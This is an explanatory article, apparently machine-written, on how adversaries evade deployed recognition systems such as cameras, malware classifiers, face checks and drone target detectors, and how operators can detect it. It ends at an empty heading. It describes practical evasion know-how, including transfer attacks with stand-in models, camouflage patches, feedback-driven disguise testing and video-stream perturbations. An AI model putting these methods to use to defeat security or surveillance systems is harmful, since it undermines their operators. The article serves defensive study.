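# Adversarial Adaptation Against Deployed Recognition Systems and How Operators Detect It

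## How recognition systems work and how they are evaded

A recognition system takes data from sensors or files and assigns it to a class, such as "military truck", "malware" or "face on the watchlist". Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in crowds, road authorities use them to catch drivers holding phones, and security companies use them to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Some people try to cause wrong classifications by repainting vehicles, setting out decoys (objects built to pass for something else), rewriting malicious code or showing the camera a false face. Adversarial adaptation occurs when an adversary keeps changing appearance or behaviour in response to a system already in use. To detect it, an operator first needs to know what the system measures and which of its errors leave evidence.

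### Scores, thresholds and errors

The recognition model is a program that assigns objects to categories, using internal settings learned from labelled examples. It works on an object's signature, which is everything the sensors can observe about it, such as colour, shape, heat, radar return or, for software, the structure of the code. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a classifier as a function that takes a list of measurements and returns one of a fixed set of categories. Training divides the space of possible measurements into regions, one per category, and the border between two regions is the decision boundary. A truck whose measurements lie near the boundary can change category after a much smaller change than one whose measurements lie deep inside the "truck" region.

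A deployed recognition system usually gives each input a score for how well it fits the class of interest. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any input whose score reaches it. In live facial recognition, for instance, the score measures how closely a passing face resembles a photograph on a watchlist.

Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so an operator cannot improve one with the threshold without paying in the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives measured figures for one product, searching a watchlist of 180,000 faces:

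| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alerts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Going from 48 false alerts to none costs more than ten points of detection. (The laboratory expects the false alarm rate to shrink in proportion to the watchlist, so a list of 18,000 faces would produce about a tenth as many false alerts at the same threshold.)

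These figures could be calculated only because the testers had ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case from a source other than the model. The test used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, during which 401 volunteers mingled with the public. Each volunteer wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned for every walk past the cameras, giving 3,988 passes with a known identity.

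A force cannot calculate a system's detection rate without knowing which wanted people passed the camera, because a person the system misses produces no alert and so no record to check. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the professional guidance for British police, states that a force can generate the rate only by "seeding" known people into the crowd and counting the alerts. False alarms are much easier to count, because each one produces an alert that an officer finds to be wrong, and published statistics tend to focus on them. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts in more than three million scanned faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That rate does not measure how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

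### A roadside camera on an ordinary day

In an invented example, a roadside camera system photographs 10,000 vehicles a day, 200 of which are targets. It flags 90% of the targets (180 vehicles) and 1% of the other 9,800 (98 vehicles). The operator therefore receives 278 flags a day, and 20 targets drive past unflagged.

The system flags only 1% of harmless vehicles, but they outnumber targets 49 to 1, so about 35% of its flags are false. This is normal for systems that search for something rare, and it is why most of them have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it.

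Real roadside systems are even more lopsided. Queensland's transport department uses cameras to detect drivers who are using phones or not wearing seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the system made 208.4 million automatic assessments in 2024, though one photograph can lead to several assessments, so this is not a count of vehicles. The model filtered out 98.7% of them and left 2.7 million for people to review. After reviews by the vendor and then the state revenue office, 114,000 fines were issued, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Reviewers supply ground truth only for the assessments that reach them, so any offence the model scored too low is among the other 205.7 million and appears in neither the review queue nor the count of fines.

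### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, while poisoning means corrupting the training data to produce a faulty model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage.

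Miller and colleagues describe how early spam filters suffered from both evasion and poisoning. In evasion, a spammer could pad an advertisement with words common in ordinary mail so that the unchanged filter would let it through. In poisoning, a spammer could send ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The filter would treat this mail as confirmed spam and train on it, so it would learn to associate ordinary correspondence with spam and could block legitimate mail from other people.

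Where an operator can find the problem depends on whether the attack is evasion or poisoning. Evasion changes the inputs and leaves the model as it was at its acceptance test, so inspecting the model will reveal nothing new. Under poisoning, the fault is in the model itself. The two overlap when an operator retrains a model on field data that an adversary has influenced.

Drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. It often has causes other than evasion, such as winter light, a dirty lens or a new type of lorry. Some of these inputs are out of distribution, which means unlike the data on which the model trained. The facial recognition trials give an idea of how much performance can vary without an adversary. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory measured a detection rate of 84.2% on Oxford Street on 7 July 2022 and 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus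 three weeks later. The software and the threshold were the same, the weather was bright on every day of filming, and the volunteers had instructions to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. Different volunteers attended on different days, so the location may not explain all of the nine-point gap.

Evasion does not always show up as drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth (2026)* points out that fraudsters shape their transactions to match those of legitimate customers, so the input statistics look unchanged while the fraud detection model becomes less reliable. Drift caused by adversaries is called adversarial drift, and distinguishing it from harmless drift is a separate problem.

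### Adversarial examples

Most evasion in the field is crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a real company's site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues also report that ID.me, a face recognition service that American state agencies used to verify unemployment claims, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. The count excludes any attempts that the service missed.

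An adversarial example, in the narrower sense, is an input that someone has altered by calculation. Work on spam filters had shown by 2004 that simple classifiers were open to this. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way of doing it to more complex models, including the neural networks that now do most image recognition. The idea is to start from a picture that the model classifies correctly and to search for a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that carries the picture across the decision boundary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the condition in a form that fits on one line:

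arg max_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change and y is the correct class. The term p(c | x + δ) is the probability that the model assigns to class c for the altered picture, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest probability. The left half therefore requires the model's answer to be wrong, and the right half requires the size of the change, ‖δ‖, to stay under a small limit ε. In a common benchmark with pixel values between 0 and 1, no value may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

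That limit leaves attackers ample room. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.78% of the ordinary test pictures correctly and 0% of them under attack. Their explanation is that the set of images such a network confidently labels "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions in which an image of that size can vary, whereas real photographs of any one class vary in roughly 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point in the space, so a picture of a truck always has an image nearby that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets withstood attack better. A simplified mathematical model supports this correlation, but it remains unclear whether reducing the dimension of the sets would by itself make a network robust.

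The standard remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. It makes models more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models hardened this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model reached 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger and more varied photographs, the 30 hardened models averaged 73.12% on ordinary pictures and 46.69% under attack, with a permitted change half as large. If the roadside camera lost six points of detection to hardening, it would miss another dozen targets every day, even when nobody attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that resist evasion and keep their accuracy an open problem. An operator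 can gain some resistance through adversarial training but will still need to watch for attacks that succeed.

In the benchmarks, the attacker can also change individual pixels, which the owner of a truck cannot do. The owner has to change the truck itself, and the change has to work despite distance, viewing angle, weather and the limits of the camera. For this reason, research on object detectors, the models that locate things in a picture as well as naming them, concentrates on physical changes. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defending such detectors, lists printed patches, repeating textures that work from several angles, and clothing whose pattern resembles ordinary camouflage. Other researchers have misled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. Most of these changes are plainly visible to a person at the roadside and look odd rather than alarming, while ordinary repainting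 does not look odd.

### What the operator sees after the repainting

Now suppose the adversary repaints 80 of the 200 target vehicles, and the detection rate on those 80 falls to 30%. The system still flags 90% of the 120 vehicles in their old colours, which is 108, but it flags only 24 of the repainted ones. In total it flags 132 targets and misses 68. The harmless traffic has not changed, so the system still raises 98 false alarms.

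| | Ordinary day | After the repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 180 | 132 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
| Flags the operator receives | 278 | 230 |
| Targets missed | 20 | 68 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 66% |

The operator has the 230 flags. If people review each one, the operator also knows that 132 were real targets and 98 were not. The operator cannot fill in the last two rows of the table, because that requires ground truth about vehicles the system never flagged.

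The fall from 278 flags to 230 is not enough to show that the adversary repainted its vehicles. The total would also be about 230 if nobody had repainted anything and only 147 targets had used the road that day, because of a holiday or a closed bridge. At the old detection rate of 90%, the system would flag about 132 of them, in addition to the usual 98 or so false alarms. The false alarm rate is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and a public report like the one the Metropolitan Police issued would show no problem with the system.

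Detecting adversarial adaptation mostly consists of learning something about those 68 vehicles by other means. They are among the 9,770 that the system let pass that day, or about one in every 144.

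## Why a fielded system should be assumed to be under pressure

Searching for the 68 missed vehicles costs money every day, even when nobody has repainted a vehicle. The flags alone will not reveal evasion, so the operator has to decide whether to pay for the search before seeing any evidence of it. The argument for paying starts with the adversary's position.

### The argument and where it fails

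The adversary has a reason to evade recognition, which can lead to a fine, a lost truck or a blocked fraud. It learns of some of the system's successes. A driver, for example, knows when police have pulled him over. It can change its signature cheaply and try again. The model stays the same between updates, so a paint scheme that gets past it on Monday will probably get past it on Tuesday. An adversary in this position will probably find a signature that works, and will keep using it until the operator updates the model.

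In the roadside camera example, the adversary can detect a successful change much more easily than the operator can. Suppose police stop every target that the camera flags, a few kilometres down the road. The adversary repaints ten vehicles and sends them past. Police would have stopped about nine of them in their old colours. If police stop only three, the adversary can be nearly certain that the paint works, because three or fewer stops would happen only about once in 110,000 trials if the paint had no effect. The operator receives about six fewer flags than the usual daily total of 278. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 11 in either direction, even if exactly 200 targets and 9,800 harmless vehicles pass every day.

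Most paint schemes may fail, but the adversary loses little more than the price of the paint on each failure, because police would have stopped nine of the ten vehicles in their old colours anyway. If one scheme in ten works, an adversary that tries twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

Each premise can fail. For example, nobody has a stake in fooling a camera that counts cars for road planners. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Some are doubtful, including attacks that would not have served a real attacker's goals, and attacks that academics made on working systems without malice, where it is unclear who else would attempt them.

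Attackers may also get little feedback. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, point out that systems that monitor a company's network for malware don't show outsiders their results, so an attacker may learn only that a planted program has stopped reporting back. They also examine a published attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. It partly worked when a doctor or nurse knew 30% of a week's access log. That share was about 24,700 requests, but a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140 in that week.

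Changing a vehicle's signature may also cost the adversary more than it saves, especially if the change is to the wheelbase rather than the paint. An operator who updates the model every day leaves the adversary little time to exploit a discovery, though frequent retraining on field data also gives the adversary more chances to poison the model.

For these reasons, operators should plan for continuous pressure by default, though there can be exceptions. An operator who wants to spend less on monitoring should be able to say which of these reasons does not apply to the system, and should check again whenever the system's use changes. For example, drivers gain a reason to evade a traffic-counting camera once the authority starts using it to charge tolls.

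### Striped trucks

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May, according to *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg. One of the drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly uses AI to help find targets. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, software may flag an object, a human operator selects it, and the drone then flies itself to the target.

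On 31 May 2026 a Russian news site showed a KAMAZ truck with black and white stripes from its cab to its wheels. According to www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), the pattern was meant to counter the Hornet's optical systems. By 4 June, when RFE/RL reported on the trucks, a second pattern had appeared, with swirls instead of straight stripes. The War Zone, a defence news site, found examples on both Ural and KAMAZ trucks and noted that the white paint had been applied directly over the dark green.

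Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a pattern missing from the training images would certainly affect the detector. He said designers cannot simply make the model more tolerant, because a drone that recognises military buses must not mistake school buses for them. A narrower category lets an adversary avoid recognition with a smaller change.

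According to Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, stripes on Russian trucks make them look unlike the model's training data. A person can still recognize the trucks easily, but the developers must retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the cycle starts again. Collecting the images may be the slow part, because the vehicles the operator most needs to photograph are the ones the model is most likely to miss.

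A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but he declined to discuss specifics.

It is unclear whether the stripes on Russian trucks work. An expert quoted in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, said the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expected little effect once a human operator had the truck in view, and noted that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the paint. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports that some Ukrainian analysts argued that navies painted ships this way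 in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, and that the trick makes almost no sense against machine vision. All of these judgements rest on general principles. Measuring the effect would require detection counts for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret.

Russian commanders cannot easily tell whether the stripes work. They can see which trucks burn, but not which trucks the software flagged, and a striped truck may survive because no drone came that day. They repainted the trucks anyway. An operator should therefore expect adversaries to change their signatures on a guess, and should expect unfamiliar inputs even when the changes don't help the adversary. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, predicts that such tactics will become common as AI takes over more of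 the work from human pilots.

### Malware classifiers over time

Malware has a longer record because archives keep dated samples. Researchers can train a classifier on apps from one year and test it, unchanged, on apps from later years.

They usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

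The roadside camera scores 0.75 on its ordinary day and 0.61 after the repainting.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) made it standard to test malware classifiers on apps newer than their training data. It re-tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. When the training and test apps were drawn from the same three years, the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training set, but a deployed classifier faces families that did not exist when it was trained.

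To compare classifiers over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(x_k) is the score in month k, and N is the number of months. The metric is the average height of the performance curve, so a classifier that is perfect every month scores 1. Over 24 months, a neural network scored 0.64 and the better of the two older classifiers scored 0.58, although the older one did better in the first few months. Which model an operator should choose can depend on how long it will run before the next update.

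A much larger measurement followed in 2026. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and tested six models at increasing distances in time between training and testing. These are the ranges across the six models when they used static features, meaning features read from the app's files without running it:

| | Same period | Shorter gap | Longer gap |
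|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 88.5–91.6% | 39.4–43.9% | 28.2–35.7% |
| ROC-AUC | 97.1–98.4% | 68.4–84.6% | 79.8–85.3% |

At the shorter gap, the standard deviation of each F1 score was about 30 points, so results varied widely between tests. The second row of the table gives ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malicious app higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold. At the longer gap, the models still ranked about four in five such pairs correctly, even though their F1 scores had collapsed. Part of the loss may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores, which is easier to fix than a model that can no longer separate the classes.

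Older detectors also decay in other tests, but the measured amount varies. According to *MARD* (2026), the detection rate of a detector called DroidEvolver fell from 78.38% on apps from 2018 to 8.00% on apps from 2021. Its F1 score on the 2021 apps was 13.56%, whereas *Moirae* (2026) reports 60.23% for the same detector and year. Much of the difference presumably comes from the choice of test apps and training data.

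Each of these two papers also introduces a detector built from cooperating AI agents, which held up much better on the same years. MARD's F1 score stayed above 84% for five years, and Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. These results call for some caution because the test apps date from 2017 to 2021. If the agents use a general-purpose model trained since then, its training data may have included descriptions of the same malware, which would violate Pendlebury and colleagues' requirement that training not include knowledge of the future.

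Adversaries certainly cause some of the decay. *LAMDA* (2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that disguises its manifest (the file in which an app declares its components and permissions) to escape analysis. But harmless apps change too. *DRMD* (2025) explains that ordinary developers keep adding features while malware authors try to look more like ordinary developers, and together these changes move the data away from the training set.

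A change in the test data alone can also lower the score. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) warns that its 2021 apps included 3,897 harmless ones and only 52 malicious ones. A detector with the roadside camera's rates, 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would score 0.94 on a set with equal numbers of each and 0.68 on that mixture, even if the malware stayed the same.

The malware record is therefore good evidence that a fixed model becomes less accurate over time, but it is poor evidence of how fast adversaries alone would cause that decline. Updating helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

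### Remote face checks

Banks and public agencies increasingly check identity remotely. The applicant points a phone at their face, software compares the face with the photograph on an identity document, and a liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. These systems easily meet all four premises. A false identity is worth money, applicants learn almost immediately whether they passed, another attempt may take only a few minutes, and the model will usually be the same.

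In 2018 two people in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike moving faces, then fed them to the recognition software through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They used the false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues consider this closer to brute force than to a sophisticated attack. The application apparently allowed unlimited attempts without penalty.

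The attempts that ID.me detected in 2020 suggest that this was not an isolated trick. Both cases support the argument about incentives and feedback, but they predate current face-generation tools and don't provide a rate that an operator could use in 2026.

### Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and several people who know this literature well think it exaggerates the danger. The most detailed case for this view is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study. The study examines whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide a valuable object from American military AI.

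In digital tests, the attacks cut a small image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker had neither its training data nor its design and built a substitute model instead. Zhang and colleagues then ran tests in the desert with a Jeep, printed patches and a camera drone, attacking three object detectors they had full knowledge of. Patches added digitally to the images cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

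Researchers have estimated that a patch would need to be about the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances, which rules it out for anything that moves. They also calculated that, in video at 30 frames a second, even an attack that succeeds in 99% of frames lets the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which is doubtful for paint because the same pattern appears in every frame.

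Eykholt and colleagues object that most papers give the attacker direct access to the model and unlimited attempts, then require the defender to make the model nearly perfect without other defenses. A real system has logs, limits on attempts and people who investigate, and a real attacker must first find a way to get outputs from it.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, also notes in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. In *SABER*, its outline of a programme to attack fielded military AI as a test, DARPA writes that theoretical attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It concludes that the operational risks remain largely unknown, not that they are small.

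These criticisms are strong against calculated attacks, which optimise a pattern against a particular model. But the argument for continuous pressure assumes only an adversary that can vary its signature and notice what happens, and the critics' own evidence shows how far that can go. Zhang and colleagues also tested software that identifies speakers by voice. It was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after a well-known calculated attack. Accuracy fell to 56% when plain static was added and to 32% when the recording's sampling rate was lowered, and neither of these crude changes required any knowledge of the model.

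Evidence from working systems also suggests that attackers favour simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input will most increase a model's error, and most calculated attacks rely on it.) The paper also found cropped, masked and blurred pages among those that left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. People have known such tricks for decades, and the vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike the detector's training data. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector that the entrants could not inspect, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

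*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients against systems that detect network intrusions. It describes blind changes, made without any access to the model, as the most practical attack.

Attackers who get past a detector can still fail, because people often notice crude changes, and a page that fools the software but not the reader does little harm. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, collected real phishing pages that had slipped past a commercial detector and found most of them poorly made. The 126 people shown a selection easily recognised some pages as suspicious, but a few well-made ones deceived most participants, including computing experts.

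A crude disguise is less of a threat when a person also looks. A phishing page that passes the filter still has to convince its victim, and a drone pilot may see through a striped disguise. But nobody looks at the 9,770 vehicles that the roadside camera lets pass, so even a crude disguise works there if it fools the camera.

The absence of known calculated attacks is also only limited evidence that none have happened. The striped trucks became news because anyone with a phone could photograph them. A successful attack with a faint pattern would leave an ordinary-looking photograph among thousands of others, and incident databases depend on somebody having noticed. Such attacks may not be happening, though, and an operator could use the possibility of untraceable attacks to justify any amount of spending. It makes sense to start with what adversaries are known to do. For the roadside camera,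 that means checking unflagged traffic for new paint, covers and stickers before paying for defences against patterns that someone would have to compute. Despite their doubts, Zhang and colleagues recommend that people monitor military models for patterns of failure, because attacks that hide things are hard for the defender to notice.

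## What an adversary can learn and change

It makes sense to check first for paint, covers and stickers, based on a guess about what adversaries generally do. For a particular system, the operator can write down what the adversary can learn about the model and which parts of its own signature it can change. Security researchers call this description a threat model. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful way to check it. An attack is contrived if the adversary has an easier way to get the same result. For example, someone could defeat a stop-sign detector with a sticker computed to fool it, but throwing a plastic sheet over the sign would be easier.

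### What the adversary can learn

Some systems, such as spam filters and remote face checks, return a verdict within seconds to anyone who submits an input. Each verdict shows which side of the decision boundary the input falls on. If the system also displays its score, the adversary learns how close the input came to the boundary and whether a small change helped. Without limits on submissions, a script could submit the phishing contest winners' 320 attempts in minutes, though the queries would pass through the operator's own logs. A roadside camera has no such interface, so the closest an adversary can come to querying it is to drive past.

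An adversary with no interface to query can still learn a system's verdict from the operator's reaction. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a similar trick from the fighting at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin's unit did not know whether Russian troops had taken a certain trench, but knew they were listening to its radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to search it. Their response showed that Russian troops held the position and apparently had a prisoner. The trick deceived people rather than a classifier, but a system whose flags lead to visible action can leak information in the same way.

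The adversary learns from consequences only as fast as they arrive. If police stop flagged trucks a few kilometres down the road, the trial with ten repainted vehicles takes a morning. If the operator posts a fine three weeks later, the same trial takes three weeks, and the model may have changed by then. Consequences are also ambiguous, as they were for the striped trucks, because police may not stop a flagged truck if they are busy.

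An adversary who captures hardware can get the complete model at once. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, lists several routes to a complete model: an insider at a partner organisation, interception while several parties train a model together, cyber theft, and reverse engineering of equipment. The paper describes such a breach as unlikely for well-protected military systems but severe when it happens. The adversary can then test as many signatures as it likes in private, and what it learns stays valid until the operator replaces the model. In the roadside system, a thief who steals a camera gets the whole model if it runs inside the camera, but learns only about the lens and resolution if it runs on a central server.

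The adversary can also download a public model that does a similar job, or obtain a leaked one, and practise on that. This takes little time to arrange and leaves no trace with the operator. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies how to harden a fixed overhead traffic camera, treats this as the most practical approach for a driver who wants to hide a car with a printed patch on its roof. Researchers call this a transfer attack, because a pattern made against one model has to work on another.

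### What that knowledge is worth

*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) directly compared several levels of adversary knowledge. The researchers, mostly from FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, trained ship classifiers on photographs from a ship-spotting website. They trained some on 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships, and others on 93,000 pictures of many kinds of military and civilian ship. They then trained another network to draw a pattern on part of a frigate's photograph so that one chosen classifier would classify the frigate as a civilian ship.

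Each pattern was tested on six frigate photographs. A pattern built against a classifier trained on the small collection fooled that classifier on five of the six. It fooled a deeper classifier, also trained on the small collection, on one. It had no effect on any classifier trained on the large collection, including one with the same design as the first classifier. Pasting in pieces of cruise ships or a checkerboard fooled none of the classifiers, so the effect depended on the calculated pattern.

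Six pictures is a very small sample, and the researchers could not explain the results from one other classifier. They also trained a pattern against four classifiers at once. Each of the four then classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships, but this test included only models the pattern had been trained against.

Newer work suggests that a stand-in model can be much more useful to an attacker. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs so that one detector, the stand-in, would miss them. YOLOv5, a widely used detector that wasn't used to make the pictures, fell from 97.4% to 32.3% in average precision, a score that combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds. Multimodal language models asked whether a picture contained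 a vehicle went from 96.3% correct to about 11%.

These were edits to digital pictures, which can alter a car more freely than paint can. Still, in RAND's digital tests a substitute model also worked almost as well for the attacker as the real one. An operator whose system resembles a public model should therefore assume the adversary already has a fairly good copy to practise on. Training on data the adversary lacks may help, as it seemed to in the Norwegian test, but the evidence is thin.

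### Three ways to avoid recognition

An adversary can make its vehicles look like the background, like another class, or like nothing in the training data. It can also leave its vehicles unchanged and add false targets, which gives the operator more flags instead of fewer.

Fang and colleagues tried two ways to camouflage vehicles by matching the background. One copied the vehicle's immediate surroundings, which suits a parked vehicle but would require repainting at every stop. The other copied something common in that type of scene, so it made a car in a car park look like trees. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, the surroundings version cut one detector's average precision from 98.3% to 18.3%, and the scene version cut it to 27.5%. The best earlier method they compared left it at 66% or more.

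They also asked people which method's result best matched the area it was copying. People chose theirs in 53% of cases for the surroundings version and 85% for the scene version. They did not ask participants to find the vehicles, so the survey does not measure how often a human reviewer would miss one.

A vehicle that blends into the road keeps its size, shadow, heat and movement. A simple motion detector would still register it, so the sign of such a vehicle is a moving object that the recognition model scores low for every class.

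An adversary can make an object look like another class, as the Norwegian frigates did. The model then gives the wrong class with an ordinary, confident score. The operator can still detect the change because the imitated class grows and some of its members behave unusually. A truck painted in a supermarket's colours may fool the camera, but it will travel on roads where the supermarket has no shops. If the operator can look up the number plate, it will be registered to someone other than the supermarket.

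Zebra-striped trucks and printed patches look unlike anything in the training data. They can hide a vehicle from the model, but the patterns themselves may be easy to find. Van Etten, of the American research group IQT Labs, tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* by pasting ten published patches onto satellite images and training a detector to find the patches instead of the aircraft. The detector found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999.

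In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) designed 24 new patches, some partly transparent, and pasted them onto buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs. The vehicle detector's average F1 score was 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them. A second detector, trained on ten of the 24 patches to find the patches themselves, averaged 0.68, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were detected more often.

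The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, on which the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also lowered the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest of all 24. Van Etten suspects they escaped detection because they looked so different from the patches used in training. A patch detector is also a recognition model, so an adversary can evade it with a pattern unlike those in its training data.

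### A pattern over the whole picture

Van Lier and colleagues studied a faint pattern, which they call a "patch", laid over every frame of a video. Adding it requires access to the camera or its data stream, but not to the vehicle. They used recordings of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres, in visible light by day and in infrared by day and night. They trained a detector on the recordings, then used full knowledge of the model to calculate a pattern against it. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of the range, the same limit as in the image benchmark described earlier.

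An adversary that has the model needs very little footage of its own to calculate an effective pattern. A pattern calculated only from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's mean average precision at the other distances by 89%, from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1%. A pattern calculated from only two of the nine vehicles also worked on the other seven, with reductions of 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light.

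The pattern did not transfer well between sensors. The version made for daytime infrared reduced the score by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light, and the version made for visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. The tests used a different detector for each sensor, so they do not isolate the effect of the sensor. Adding a second type of camera does not rule out an attack, because an adversary that knows about both can plan for both. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes coloured patches designed to work on visible and infrared detectors together, and tests them with drones that carry both sensors.

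Van Lier and colleagues point to several traces the attack leaves. The pattern adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, so the compressed files may be larger, and a frequency analysis of the image may reveal the pattern. A trained observer might also see it. The attack also hid every vehicle from the detector, and a camera that suddenly detects nothing on a busy road would alarm its operators.

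### Effect against practicality

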